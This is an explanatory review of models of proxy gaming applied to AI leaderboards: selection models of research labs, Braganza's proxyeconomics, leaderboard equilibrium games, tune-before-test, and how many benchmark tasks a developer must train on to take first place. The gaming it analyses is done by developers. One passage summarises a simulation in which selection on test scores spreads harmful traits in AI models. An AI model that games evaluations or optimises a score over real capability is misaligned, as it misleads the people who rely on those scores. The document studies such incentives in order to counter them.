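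The two models differ mainly in how much a lab gains by cutting corners slightly. In Smaldino and McElreath's formula, with power at 0.8, reducing effort from 75 to 10 raises false positives from 5% to 27%. In the example above, reducing effort from 20 to 2 raises them only from about 4% to 8%, too small an increase to make up for the poorer hypotheses. If θ and γ are both 1, which makes the formulas essentially Smaldino and McElreath's, bad science still prevails even with theory. Stewart and Plotkin reply that this limit is unrealistic, because effort then can't reduce false positives at all once methods reach full efficacy. Neither team fitted its curve to data from real laboratories.

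Stewart and Plotkin test whether the good outcome is stable against small changes in behaviour, but a large change could upset it. In the table, a lab that jumped from an effort of 7 to 1 would publish almost five times as much, and others would copy it. The good outcome also depends on a single trait controlling both how well a lab chooses hypotheses and how strictly it tests them. If labs could choose carefully and test sloppily, there would be the same pressure to test less strictly as when good hypotheses take no effort to find.

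Both of these models treat the people who judge the work as fixed, but *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets reviewers adapt too. Authors choose between exploratory research and research aimed at acceptance, while reviewers choose between careful and superficial assessment. Suppose exploration is worth two units more to authors when all reviewing is careful, and aiming for acceptance is worth three units more when all of it is superficial. If the difference changes linearly with the share of superficial reviews, authors do better by aiming for acceptance once that share exceeds 40%. More papers aimed at acceptance add to reviewers' workload, which makes superficial reviewing more attractive. If each side's best choice depends on the other's in this way, the model again has two stable outcomes. The paper's numerical examples are illustrative, but the mechanism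 could apply to benchmark designers, who also have limited time to check what a high score means.

### From research labs to AI developers

Each part of the model of science has a rough counterpart in AI.

| Model of science | Counterpart in AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a positive result | A high place on a leaderboard | The score partly measures capability |
| Copying a productive lab | Further training of a successful model, imitation of its recipe, hiring its engineers | Developers can copy selectively |
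| Death of a lab | Withdrawal of a model, or a developer's loss of funding | A large firm can outlive many weak models |
| Small random change | New data or training methods | Engineers choose most changes on purpose |

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar list, in which benchmark performance is fitness and whole trained models are the organisms. Besides the usual conditions for selection, its evolutionary account requires the tasks to stay roughly the same for a while. It describes these assumptions as more plausible for small experimental models than for the commercial market. Regulators also influence which models survive, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out.

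The difference in the table's first row matters most. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, taking more care only ever reduces a lab's publications. On a leaderboard, a more capable system scores higher, so a developer can climb by doing better work. The model's two conditions do have counterparts on leaderboards. Unpublished negative results correspond to selective submission, which Chatbot Arena allowed for a small group of favoured developers, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the analysis by Singh and colleagues that Reiter summarised. "Less effort means more output" corresponds to gaining a point by gaming with less effort than it takes to gain one by improving the system. This can hold for some tests and not others, so the model is no reason to think that decline is inevitable on every leaderboard.

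There is good evidence that AI models inherit traits, but not yet that they inherit gaming. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and build on each other's. Models from the same family had more similar published descriptions than random pairs did. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were on average more alike than parent and child, which suggests that descendants change quickly and in a common direction. For example, they tended to go from supporting many languages to supporting only English. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, labs change at random, so only selection gives their evolution a direction. On Hugging Face, the changes from parent to child also have a direction, so the transmission term in the Price equation is not zero for these traits.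 Whether that term favours gaming is unknown, because the study covered licences, languages and documentation, not inflated scores.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models AI systems directly. Each simulated AI model carries a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one value for its test performance and another for its real effect. Models that score well leave more descendants. When the two values were unrelated, selection spread high-scoring beliefs whatever their real effect, as in the one-round example. High-scoring harmful beliefs rose from an expected 25% at the start to about 35%, but high-scoring beneficial beliefs spread too, so the average real effect stayed near zero. When the two values matched perfectly, high-scoring harmful beliefs disappeared. In a version with three types of belief and random mutation, strong selection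 drove test scores close to their maximum while the average real effect remained slightly negative.

### A handful of firms

Smaldino and McElreath's population has 100 labs, but only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, and chance matters more in small groups. The Moran model, a standard tool of population genetics, replaces one competitor at a time with a copy of another. A habit with no advantage that starts in one of 100 competitors has a 1% chance of spreading to all of them. If competitors with the habit are 20% more likely to be copied than those without it, the chance rises to 17%. With five competitors, the same advantage raises the chance only from 20% to 28%. So if the leading AI companies all came to share a habit of gaming the metric, that would be weak evidence that selection had favoured it. Selection has more variants to act on inside a company, where engineers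 may compare thousands of training runs.

The model's timescale doesn't transfer to AI either, so its graphs can't be used to predict when AI evaluation would decline. The model replaces one lab per step, so a million steps replace the whole population 10,000 times. If developers replaced their AI systems every six months, that would take 5,000 years. Real change could be far quicker, because engineers make large changes on purpose and copy what works. Smaldino and McElreath expect deliberate copying of successful labs to speed up the process.

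Large firms may also stay different from one another. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) presents a model in which developers divide their investment among abilities such as coding and mathematics to beat rivals in comparisons. Developers with the same strengths can end up with the same profile, while those with different strengths may specialise. In data from LM Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, the top became more crowded, but developers kept advantages in particular categories. The simulated labs, by contrast, all drift towards the same minimum of effort. However, Raman and colleagues do not separate gaming from real ability, so developers with distinct strengths could still game the leaderboards in the same ways.

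Checking is easier when there are few competitors. Smaldino and McElreath thought replication would work only if scientists repeated every published study several times, which they considered implausible. In their simulation, careless labs survive because some are never checked. An independent evaluator could plausibly retest every model in a leaderboard's top ten on new tasks, so none would go unchecked. But the retest has to be better than the original test. If it uses the leaderboard's format, a model trained for that format will still pass, much as a careless lab confirms a false finding.

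Stewart and Plotkin's more hopeful result carries over less well to AI developers. A developer may rise in rank by working out why a training method succeeds, just as labs in their model publish more by choosing better hypotheses. But careful research doesn't prevent the same developer from also training for the test. A developer can also make a large jump instead of moving in small steps, by adding a benchmark's answers to its training data, and the good outcome in their model has no protection against such jumps.

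## Can strong competition push out the competitors who contribute most?

The simulated labs in Smaldino and McElreath's model never work harder because they have fallen behind, never give up, and never care whether their findings are true. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) models competitors who can respond in these ways and who still inherit working methods. In this model, competition makes the field work harder up to a point. Beyond that, it discourages or removes some of the competitors who do the most useful work. But if competitors care about the work itself, the field doesn't end up working only for the score.

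### How the model works

The model has 100 agents, which can stand for people or organisations. Imagine two arrows drawn from the same point, one for the proxy and one for the goal. The goal angle, γ, is the angle between them. Each agent has a third arrow, whose length is its effort. The practice angle, θ, is the angle between this arrow and the proxy arrow. It represents the agent's way of working, from purely proxy-oriented (θ = 0) to purely goal-oriented (θ = γ). The agent's output is then

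proxy value = cos(θ) × effort

goal value = cos(γ − θ) × effort.

On a leaderboard, the proxy value would be the score and the goal value would be capability. An agent that works only for the proxy adds cos(γ) to the goal value for each unit of effort, so Braganza uses cos(γ) to measure the proxy's information. It is 1 for a perfect proxy, 0.71 at 45° and 0 at 90°. Above 90° it is negative, so working only for the proxy reduces the goal value. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes how French officials in Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats in 1902 by paying residents for each rat's tail. Soon rats without tails were running through the city, and some residents were breeding rats for the reward.

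At each time step, every agent tries out several changes to its effort and picks the one that gives it the highest utility:

utility = *g* × goal value + prospect − effort²/talent.

The number *g* is the strength of the agent's intrinsic motivation, or how much it cares about the goal for its own sake. Talent makes effort less burdensome. The prospect depends on how far the agent's proxy value is from a survival threshold, which separates winners from losers. An agent *d* points above the threshold gains *d*^0.88, and an agent *d* points below it loses 2.25 times that amount. Braganza takes this S-shaped curve from prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses.

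The intensity of competition, *c*, is the share of agents that lose. At *c* = 0.9, only the top tenth win. After the agents adjust their effort, the program removes each loser with probability *p*, usually 10%. A newcomer replaces each removed agent and inherits the practice angle of a randomly chosen winner, with a small random change. But it draws its talent at random from a distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1.

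### Losing while contributing more

Suppose the goal angle is 45°. Agent A puts all its effort of 10 into the proxy, so its proxy value is 10 and its goal value is 7.1. Agent B puts all its effort of 12 into the goal, so its proxy value is 8.5 and its goal value is 12. If the survival threshold is a proxy value of 9, B is a loser even though it contributes 70% more to the goal than A. If nothing changes, the program has about a 65% chance of removing B within ten steps.

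In the full model, B would reconsider its effort before then. To reach the threshold, A needs an effort of 9 and B needs 12.7. If both have a talent of 10, this effort reduces A's utility by 8.1 and B's by 16.2. Without intrinsic motivation, the effort is still worthwhile for A, but B does better by cutting its effort to about 5.8 and accepting the penalty for losing. Its utility is then −12.5 instead of −16.2. B now contributes 5.8 to the goal, less than A's 6.4, so most of the harm comes from discouragement, before anyone removes B. If B had a talent of 12, it would choose an effort of about 7.1 and lose while still contributing more than A.

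In Braganza's simulations, some talented agents lost despite contributing more to the goal than many winners did. Under mild competition, the most goal-oriented agents worked hardest, because they needed extra effort to clear the threshold. Under intense competition, they were among the least motivated. Each agent that gave up lowered the threshold a little, which could tempt others to try again.

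Intrinsic motivation keeps B working but doesn't always prevent it from being pushed out. With *g* = 1, B makes the effort to reach a threshold of 9. If the threshold rises to 10, B does best to stop at an effort of about 11.5 and lose, while A clears the threshold and contributes only 7.1. The field then loses a lot when B is removed, because B is still working hard.

### How much competition is best

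With a goal angle of 45° and no intrinsic motivation, the average proxy and goal values after 100 steps were both highest when about 60% of agents were losers. Under weaker competition, agents had less reason to work, and fewer of the less talented ones left the competition. Under very strong competition, so many agents gave up that average effort fell. When Braganza switched off the removal of losers, a similar peak appeared at about 70%, so the peak comes mainly from discouragement.

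The level of competition that produces the best scores is not always the best for the goal. At a goal angle of 90°, the proxy value still peaked at about 60% losers, but the goal value was highest under much weaker competition. An earlier version of the work, *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019), reports a milder case with a goal angle of 45° and *g* = 1. There the goal value stopped improving at about 40% losers and the proxy value at about 60%. In both cases, someone who adjusted the competition to maximise scores would make it too intense for the goal.

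Scores can also mislead people about motivation. When the goal angle is above 90°, agents who care about the goal may produce a lower proxy value than agents who don't. A manager who sees only the proxy might then conclude that caring about the goal is harmful.

In the model, competition tends to keep talented agents in the field. But newcomers inherit practice angles and not talent, so the shift towards the proxy builds up over generations while the gain in talent doesn't. This contrast is probably too sharp for AI developers, because code, data and engineering knowledge make later work easier and pass from one AI system to the next much as test-oriented habits do. The model may therefore understate what AI gains from selection.

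### Why corruption levels off

Braganza calls practices more corrupt the closer they are to the proxy arrow, whether or not anyone is dishonest. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, care fell to its minimum, but in Braganza's, the average practice moved towards the proxy and stopped before reaching it. This was in runs of 10,000 steps with a goal angle of 45° and *g* = 1. The practice stopped at a similar angle at every level of competition, though it got there sooner when competition was stronger. By then, the goal value was highest when only about 20% of competitors lost.

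A simplified version of the model helps to explain this. Suppose each point of proxy value is worth one unit to an agent, whatever its rank. The agent's best effort is then

effort = (talent/2) × (cos(θ) + *g* cos(γ − θ)).

The table shows the results for a talent of 10, a goal angle of 45° and *g* = 1.

| Practice angle | Effort | Proxy value | Goal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 8.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
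| 11.25° | 9.1 | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| 22.5° | 9.2 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 45° | 8.5 | 6.0 | 8.5 |

An agent at 0° turns effort into score most efficiently, but it gets less satisfaction from its work than an agent at 11.25°, so it works less and scores lower. Selection by score therefore pulls practices towards 11.25° and no further. In general, the highest score occurs where

tan(2θ) = *g* sin(γ) / (1 + *g* cos(γ)).

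This formula depends only on the goal angle and intrinsic motivation, not on talent or competition. If *g* is zero, the highest score is at 0°, which means complete corruption.

In Braganza's tests of the full model, the goal angle and intrinsic motivation also set the final level of corruption, while the share of losers and the chance of removal set how fast it got there. The spread of talent and the number of agents mostly affected how much the results varied. The size of inherited changes mattered only when the final practice lay outside the range that agents started with. For instance, if every agent began fully goal-oriented and copies were exact, selection had no differences in practice to act on, so corruption never began.

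Braganza also let agents choose their own practice angle instead of inheriting it. The agents then settled almost at once on roughly twice the previous angle, which meant less corruption. In the simplified version the ratio is exactly two, because an agent free to choose would pick 22.5°, where its utility is highest. Selection favours whatever scores best, but an agent that cares about the goal will give up some score for it. AI engineers choose many of their methods deliberately, so this version may describe them better. But freedom to choose helps only if they care about capability. With *g* = 0, agents would turn to the proxy sooner.

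Braganza calls the final state "lock-in" because the field stays partly corrupt even though every agent values the goal and knows that it is falling short. Those who have won under a measure also tend to decide what counts as success, which makes the measure harder to replace. This is partly true in AI too, since OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified and also competes on it.

### Which assumptions carry the results

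Discouragement and the peak in effort depend on the S-shaped prospect curve. When Braganza replaced it with a straight line and let winners reproduce in proportion to their proxy value, both disappeared, but corruption still levelled off short of the maximum. Braganza acknowledges that a curve based on individual psychology may not hold for laboratories or companies. A well-funded company that falls behind, for example, may spend more instead of giving up. The levelling-off is therefore the safer result to apply to AI developers.

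It still requires that agents care about the goal and know how much they contribute to it, which Braganza combines into the strength of intrinsic motivation. A developer that measures its progress only on public benchmarks may care a great deal about capability but not notice that its methods have stopped improving capability. In the model, that developer would behave as if *g* were low.

The goal angle in the model is also the same for everyone and never changes. On real leaderboards, one developer may find a trick that others don't know about, or the organisers may replace the test. Losers in the model have no other way to succeed, whereas an AI developer with a low rank can still find customers who test its product themselves.

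Some of the model's behaviour matches evidence from contests. Braganza cites experiments and field observations in which effort was highest at intermediate levels of competition, and experiments in which competitors split into those who tried hard and those who gave up. In studies of contests that allowed sabotage, stronger competition shifted effort towards sabotage. But Braganza found little direct experimental support for the way the model combines the two motives, and did not fit the model to data on AI developers. Testing the model on them would require measuring capability separately from leaderboard scores, and then checking whether developers with high capability and low rank cut back their work or left the field. A developer that stopped submitting models to a leaderboard might still be developing them.

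### Does a proxy always fail?

Braganza, with John and two other co-authors, later extended the argument to fields as different as neuroscience and ecology, under the name "proxy failure". They use the term for any divergence between a proxy and its goal, even a partial one. They argue that pressure towards failure arises under two conditions. The proxy must have consequences for those it measures, and the system must be complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that don't serve the goal equally well. They expect the pressure to be greater in more complex systems, but say that nobody has rigorously tested this.

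Pressure does not always lead to failure, because something may limit it. An interview published by the University of Bonn (2023) gives the example of a firm whose internal performance indicators lead it to make unusable products. Such a firm would not survive in the market, and its managers know this. Braganza doubts that whole systems such as academia or the market itself face a similar check, since nothing selects among them. A leaderboard falls between these cases because it can lose users to a better one, but only if they find out that its rankings have been misleading.

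Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* asks when maximising a proxy does harm, and criticises an earlier answer by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In their model, the true value of a situation depends on many features, the proxy includes only some of them, and resources are limited. Maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level. They concluded that, under a certain mathematical condition, this eventually makes things worse. Neth replies that their condition guarantees harm only if the omitted features can fall low enough.

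Neth's example has two features, *x* and *y*, which can't fall below zero. The true value is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x* alone, and the limit on resources is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. For an AI model, *x* might be coding skill, which a leaderboard measures, and *y* might be reliability, which it doesn't. The best possible result is about 3.32 of each, for a true value of 6.64. Maximising *x* alone leads to 4.25 of *x* and none of *y*. This lowers the true value for a developer who started with 3 of each, but raises it slightly for one who started with 2 of each.

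Neth proposes two conditions in place of the earlier one. If every best possible situation includes more than the minimum of some feature the proxy omits, maximising the proxy will miss the best result. If some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and its falling to that minimum would make things worse overall whatever else improved, maximising the proxy will make things worse than they are today. The second condition holds for the developer who started with 3 of each but not for the one who started with 2.

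Both conditions concern the long run, after someone has pushed the proxy as far as it will go. The agents in Braganza's model stop earlier because effort lowers their utility and, if *g* is above zero, because they care about the goal.

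## If developers respond rationally to a leaderboard, will its ranking still be right?

Some agents in Braganza's model hold back from gaming because they care about the work itself. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, consider developers who care only about rank and cost. They prove that if such developers settle on fixed amounts of gaming, none of them games the leaderboard and the ranking is right. But when a higher rank is worth more than it costs to reach, developers can't settle, because at least one can always gain by changing how much it games.

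### How the game works

The evaluator first announces the test and how it will score the models. Each developer already has a model of fixed capability. The developers know how capable all the models are, but the evaluator doesn't. They then simultaneously decide how much to train their models for the test. This training raises scores but not capability, so it counts as gaming. A developer's pay-off is the reward for its rank minus the cost of its training. Rewards include users, publicity and funding, which the evaluator does not control.

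Chen and colleagues assume that the cost of training rises at least in proportion to the amount of training. With equal training, the more capable model scores higher. Training has diminishing returns, and every model's score eventually levels off. A less capable model needs more training than a more capable one to reach a given score, and this difference does not shrink as the target score rises.

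An outcome is stable if it is a Nash equilibrium, so that no developer gains by changing its own amount of training alone.

### An arms race between two developers

Suppose developer A's model scores 70 without special training and developer B's scores 68. Each extra point costs one unit, and neither can add more than 15 points. A wins ties, and first place is worth ten units more than second.

If neither developer trains, B can train just enough to gain slightly more than two points, take first place and come out almost eight units ahead. A can then retake the lead for a fraction of a unit. They keep overtaking each other until A reaches 78, where B would have to spend more than the prize is worth. B then stops training altogether. But this means A has wasted its eight units, since 70 is enough to beat 68. So A stops training too, and B has the same reason to train as it did at the start.

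No other pair of choices is stable either. Whoever comes last does best to spend nothing, and the leader does best to spend only enough to stay ahead. If A leads, it spends nothing, and B can then overtake it. If B leads, it needs just over two points to stay ahead, and A can then overtake it by spending almost nothing.

Now suppose first place is worth only 1.5 units more than second. B would have to spend more than two units to gain 1.5, so it stays in second place. In the only stable outcome, neither developer trains and A ranks first.

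Chen and colleagues prove the same for any number of developers, provided that ties don't go to the less capable model. If narrowly overtaking the model directly above would cost each developer below first place at least as much as the extra reward for doing so, it is a stable outcome for nobody to train. If it would cost even one of them less than the extra reward, there is no stable outcome.

A wrong order can't last, because at least one developer would do better by changing what it does. Suppose B has trained up to 75 and A has stopped at 72. B has spent seven units, so first place must be worth at least seven, or B would do better to drop out. But A could take first place for slightly more than three units, so if A has no reason to train further, first place can't be worth much more than three.

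Long leaderboards are fragile because one pair of models with close scores is enough to make the ranking unstable. Scores are especially likely to be close when nearly every model has mastered a test or nearly every model fails it.

### Which rewards cause the trouble

*Leaderboard Incentives* attributes the arms race to flat or small differences in reward in two introductory passages. But according to Theorem 4.6, the arms race comes from large differences in reward between adjacent ranks, as in the example.

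Suppose four ranks share a total reward of 12 units, and overtaking a neighbour always takes effort worth three units. If the winner takes everything, the second developer can gain 12 units for that effort, and there is no stable outcome. If the ranks earn 6, 4, 2 and 0, each step up brings only two units, so nobody trains. If the top two earn six each, developers compete for second place instead of first.

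Chen and colleagues state in their abstract that current benchmarks lead to games without a Nash equilibrium. This follows only if, for at least one rank, the extra reward for moving up exceeds the effort of overtaking, and they did not measure rewards. The assumption is plausible for a prominent leaderboard, since in their experiment a few minutes' worth of training examples could change a ranking.

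### How wrong the ranking gets

The theorem doesn't determine which model will rank first when no outcome is stable. Chen and colleagues consider only choices made without randomness, but real developers can keep their training secret and so be unpredictable to one another. If A and B may choose at random, the example with a prize of ten units has an equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. Each developer spends nothing 20% of the time, and otherwise aims for a score picked uniformly at random between 70 and 78.

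B then trains 80% of the time and wins 60% of those contests, so the less capable model comes first 48% of the time. Together, the two developers spend an average of eight units competing for a prize worth ten. A buyer who picks the winner gets the better model only 52% of the time, even though both developers know which model is better.

The ranking is more likely to be right when A's natural lead is larger relative to the prize. If the lead would take B *h* units to close and the prize is worth *V*, with *h* less than *V*, B wins with probability (1 − (*h*/*V*)²)/2. If A led by five points instead of two, B would win 37.5% of the time.

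### Tune-before-test

An evaluator who can't change the rewards may still be able to increase the effort a developer needs to overtake a rival. Under tune-before-test, the evaluator gives every submitted model the same training for the test before scoring it. Training has diminishing returns, so any extra training for the test by a developer then raises the model's score by less.

Suppose *n* steps of training bring A's model to a score of 90 − 20/(1 + *n*/100) and B's to 88 − 20/(1 + *n*/100). The models start at 70 and 68 as before, and the table shows what happens when the evaluator trains both equally.

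| Common training steps | A's score | B's score | Extra steps B needs to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 68 | 11 |
| 100 | 80 | 78 | 50 |
| 300 | 85 | 83 | 267 |
| 900 | 88 | 86 | No amount is enough |

The gap in scores is two points in every row, but closing it gets much harder down the table. If first place is worth 200 steps of training to B, it will train for the test in the first two cases but not in the last two. Chen and colleagues prove that more common training never makes overtaking easier, so once there is enough to remove the incentive to game, adding more does not reduce stability.

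They tested these ideas on five Qwen2.5 language models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Capability can't be observed directly, so they used size as a stand-in. They trained each model on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, for up to 3,000 steps of eight examples each, and fitted a curve to its scores. Without common training, 18 extra steps (144 examples) were enough for some model to overtake the next larger one. After 3,000 common steps, overtaking would take at least 384,668 more steps.

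The larger figure comes from extending the fitted curves to more than 100 times the range of the data, so only its rough size is reliable. Results on eight other benchmarks mostly fitted the assumptions. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, further training couldn't bring a smaller model level with a larger one. In that case no developer would have a reason to game the benchmark, but Chen and colleagues expect rival companies' models to be closer in capability than these were.

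The evaluator may need far fewer than 3,000 steps. Chen and colleagues estimate that, for the pair of models hardest to stabilise, about four common steps would deter overtaking even if the higher rank were worth 1,000 steps of training. Their formula gives this number only up to a constant factor, so an evaluator would want a generous margin.

### Do rankings agree better after common training?

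The method, called train-before-test, comes from Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt's *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026). They ranked 61 open models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after training each model on each benchmark's own practice data. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders.

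The average tau between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. This means that, on average, two benchmarks ranked about 76% of pairs of models in the same order before the common training and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

Agreement does not show that the rankings are right, since the training itself might have imposed a common order. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that it did not. Before any extra training, they also ranked the models by how well they predicted text written in 2025, after the models' release. For models without instruction training (training to follow users' requests), this ranking had an average tau of 0.78 with the later benchmark rankings, so the common training seems to have uncovered differences that already existed. For instruction-trained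 models, which are closer to what most customers use, the figure was only 0.51.

The choice of benchmarks may also make the method look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks on which training behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. Most of the remaining tests were multiple-choice, and no model had more than 14 billion parameters, so it is hard to say how well the method would work for today's largest models or for long agentic tasks.

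### What tune-before-test costs

The evaluator has to pay to train every model on every benchmark. Zhang and colleagues reply that evaluators need fewer benchmarks if the benchmarks' rankings agree. Many newer benchmarks also come without practice data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* proposes a form of reinforcement learning (training by reward) that needs no separate practice data. This method made rankings agree about as well as the original method did, and gave more stable results on a reasoning benchmark.

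Access is a harder problem. Some companies don't let outsiders train their models, so evaluators can't tune those models before testing them. A leaderboard that required tune-before-test might lose the models its readers most want to compare.

The rule also turns the score into a measure of how good a model becomes after preparation, which suits a company that plans to adapt a model to its own work. A customer who will use the model as sold needs to know how it performs without that preparation, and models can rank differently on that measure.

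Common training doesn't deal with every kind of gaming either. It gives all the models practice at the type of question, but a model that has memorised the answers keeps its advantage over models that haven't. Private tests address that problem more directly. Developers might also learn to build models that respond unusually well to the evaluator's training, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that common training may blur the difference between general ability and the ability to adapt.

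### Unequal costs and noisy scores

In the basic game, the same amount of gaming takes every developer the same effort. In practice, a developer with spare computing power or inside knowledge of a test may find gaming easier. Chen and colleagues show how to rewrite a game in which gaming is easier for some developers as one in which it is equally hard for all, by relabelling the scores. But their theorem requires the more capable model to score higher for the same effort, and this may no longer hold, because the relabelled scores reflect ease of gaming as well as capability.

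In the two-developer example, a wrong order still can't be stable when costs differ, because the leader cuts its spending and the loser overtakes when the margin is tiny. But stable outcomes become rarer. If gaming costs B half as much as it costs A, a prize of 1.5 units is now enough to start the race. With a prize of ten units and developers choosing at random, B comes first 75% of the time.

Noise in the scores changes the game more fundamentally, because a small lead no longer guarantees first place. An extra point only makes winning a little more likely, so developers can settle on a positive amount of gaming. Chen and colleagues leave noisy evaluation to future work. They suggest reading their scores as averages over noise, but the reward depends on the ranking that actually appears, which noise can change.

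Suppose the difference between A's and B's scores has a random error with a standard deviation of five points. The prize is still ten units, but adding *e* points now costs *e*²/10. An extra point raises each developer's chance of winning by the same amount, so both add the same number, about 3.7. A keeps its average lead of two points and comes first 66% of the time, as it would if neither had trained. The gaming wastes resources but leaves the order right on average.

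But if gaming costs B half as much as it costs A, B adds about 7.5 points and A about 3.75. B then leads by 1.75 points on average and comes first 64% of the time, even though A is better. This outcome is stable, and both developers game the metric. So the guarantee that a stable ranking is correct can fail when scores are noisy and gaming costs differ.

Noise also gives developers a reason to enter many similar models, since one may score well by luck. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proposes a correction for leaderboards based on users' votes. Each developer ranks its own models, and each model's score is capped at the lowest score among the models ranked above it. If a developer enters ten equally good variants, its best corrected score is the score of the variant it ranked first, and the other nine can't raise it.

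Developers may have reasons to rank their models dishonestly. Suppose a developer can't win the overall leaderboard but could win the one for open models. If it truthfully ranks a closed model above its open one, an unlucky score for the closed model will drag the open one down. The paper therefore considers a version that overrides developers' rankings once there are enough votes to tell the models apart.

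### When developers can also do real work

In Chen and colleagues' model, a bigger prize can only encourage gaming, because developers can't put resources into anything else. In Qiu, Yu and Xu's *Performance Manipulation* (2026), competitors choose between creative effort, which works better for people with more ability, and mechanistic effort, such as trying thousands of settings, which works equally well for everyone. Scores are noisy, and competitors know their own ability but not their rivals'.

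This contest has a stable outcome, in which average scores never fall as ability rises. Qiu and colleagues define manipulation as responding to competition with more mechanistic effort but no more creative effort than one would put in alone. The least able competitors do this, while the more able increase their creative effort too. If mechanistic effort becomes productive enough, for instance because AI tools do most of it, everyone abandons creative effort. All competitors then have the same average score, so luck alone determines the ranking.

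Qiu and colleagues also find that steeper prizes reduce the share of competitors who manipulate, because they draw more people into creative work. But Chen and colleagues prove that steeper prizes make an arms race more likely. Which result applies depends on whether developers still have time to improve their models when they respond to the prize. A laboratory planning next year's model does, but one with a finished model and a week until release can do little except prepare for the test. Even when creative effort is possible, the least able competitors respond to steeper prizes with more mechanistic effort.

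Qiu and colleagues checked their model against 28 contests held from 2010 to 2021 on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. They used a language model to count the creative and mechanistic techniques in about 1,500 entries with published code. Expert programmers used more creative techniques than other entrants and about as many mechanistic ones, and they scored about 4% higher. This fits the prediction for contests in which AI tools are weak. But only about 3% of entrants had published their code, and Kaggle based the final ranking on data for which entrants got no feedback during the contest, which limited how much they could gain by tuning to the leaderboard.

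### How many tests must a developer rig?

Many leaderboards combine results from dozens of tests, so a developer may have to game several of them to reach first place. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, treat this as bribing voters. Each test is a voter that ranks the models, and training a model on a test is a bribe that moves the model to the top of that voter's list. They calculate the fewest tests a developer would need to train on to reach first place, assuming a perfect score on each of those and no change on the rest.

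The answer depends on how the leaderboard combines the tests. It can average the scores or take each model's median score. Under pairwise majority, a model must match or beat every rival on at least half the tests. Under mean win rate, a model's result on each test is the share of models it matches or beats, and the leaderboard averages these shares.

The table gives the median across all the models in each suite. MMLU covers 57 school and professional subjects and has results for 22 models. BIG-Bench Hard consists of 24 reasoning tasks and has results for 4,507 models.

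| How the leaderboard combines tests | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Average scores are easy to rig, as a simplified case shows. Suppose a model scores 60% on each of MMLU's 57 subjects and the leader scores 70% on each. To catch up, the developer must gain 57 × 10, or 570, percentage points in total. Raising one subject from 60% to 100% gains 40 points, so doing this in 15 subjects is enough to overtake the leader.

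Suppose the leaderboard uses mean win rate, and on every subject the model beats half the field while the leader beats 90%. The gap is 40 points per subject, or 2,280 points across the 57 subjects. A perfect score on one subject raises the model's win rate there by 50 points and lowers the leader's by about five, so the developer needs perfect scores on 42 subjects to overtake the leader. Each perfect score narrows the total gap by only slightly more than the leader's advantage on that subject, compared with four times that advantage under average scores.

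Models near the top can reach first place by training on fewer benchmark tasks. When models are ranked by average score, training on five or fewer MMLU subjects would be enough for three of the 22 to rank first, including the current leader. When they are ranked by mean win rate, it would be enough only for the current leader. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five or fewer tasks would be enough for about 1% of models under average scores and 0.5% under mean win rate.

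Gordienko and colleagues also prove that, when models are ranked by mean win rate, finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to rig is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This offers little protection in practice, because ordinary software found the exact answer for both suites.

When models are ranked by mean win rate, adding or removing one can change the order of the others, and tiny differences in score can matter a lot when models are close. For these reasons, HELM, a collection of benchmarks, switched from mean win rate to average scores for its 2025 leaderboard.

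The figures are minimums, since real training rarely produces perfect scores and may harm performance elsewhere. But the number of tests is an imperfect measure of difficulty. A developer who collects practice questions for 16 MMLU subjects could probably do the same for all 57 with little more work, although Gordienko and colleagues argue that training on more tests is easier to detect. They also assume that rivals don't respond. In Chen and colleagues' game, a rule that makes rigging harder would help in the same way as tune-before-test, but only if the added effort of overtaking the next model up outweighed the reward.

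### Can rivals keep different strengths?

In Raman and colleagues' model, mentioned earlier, developers competing on a single ranking can specialise instead of all pursuing the same thing. Their reward is the share of comparisons they win, and a slightly better AI model wins slightly more often, so the reward does not jump when one developer overtakes another. A stable outcome exists if the returns to investment diminish quickly enough.

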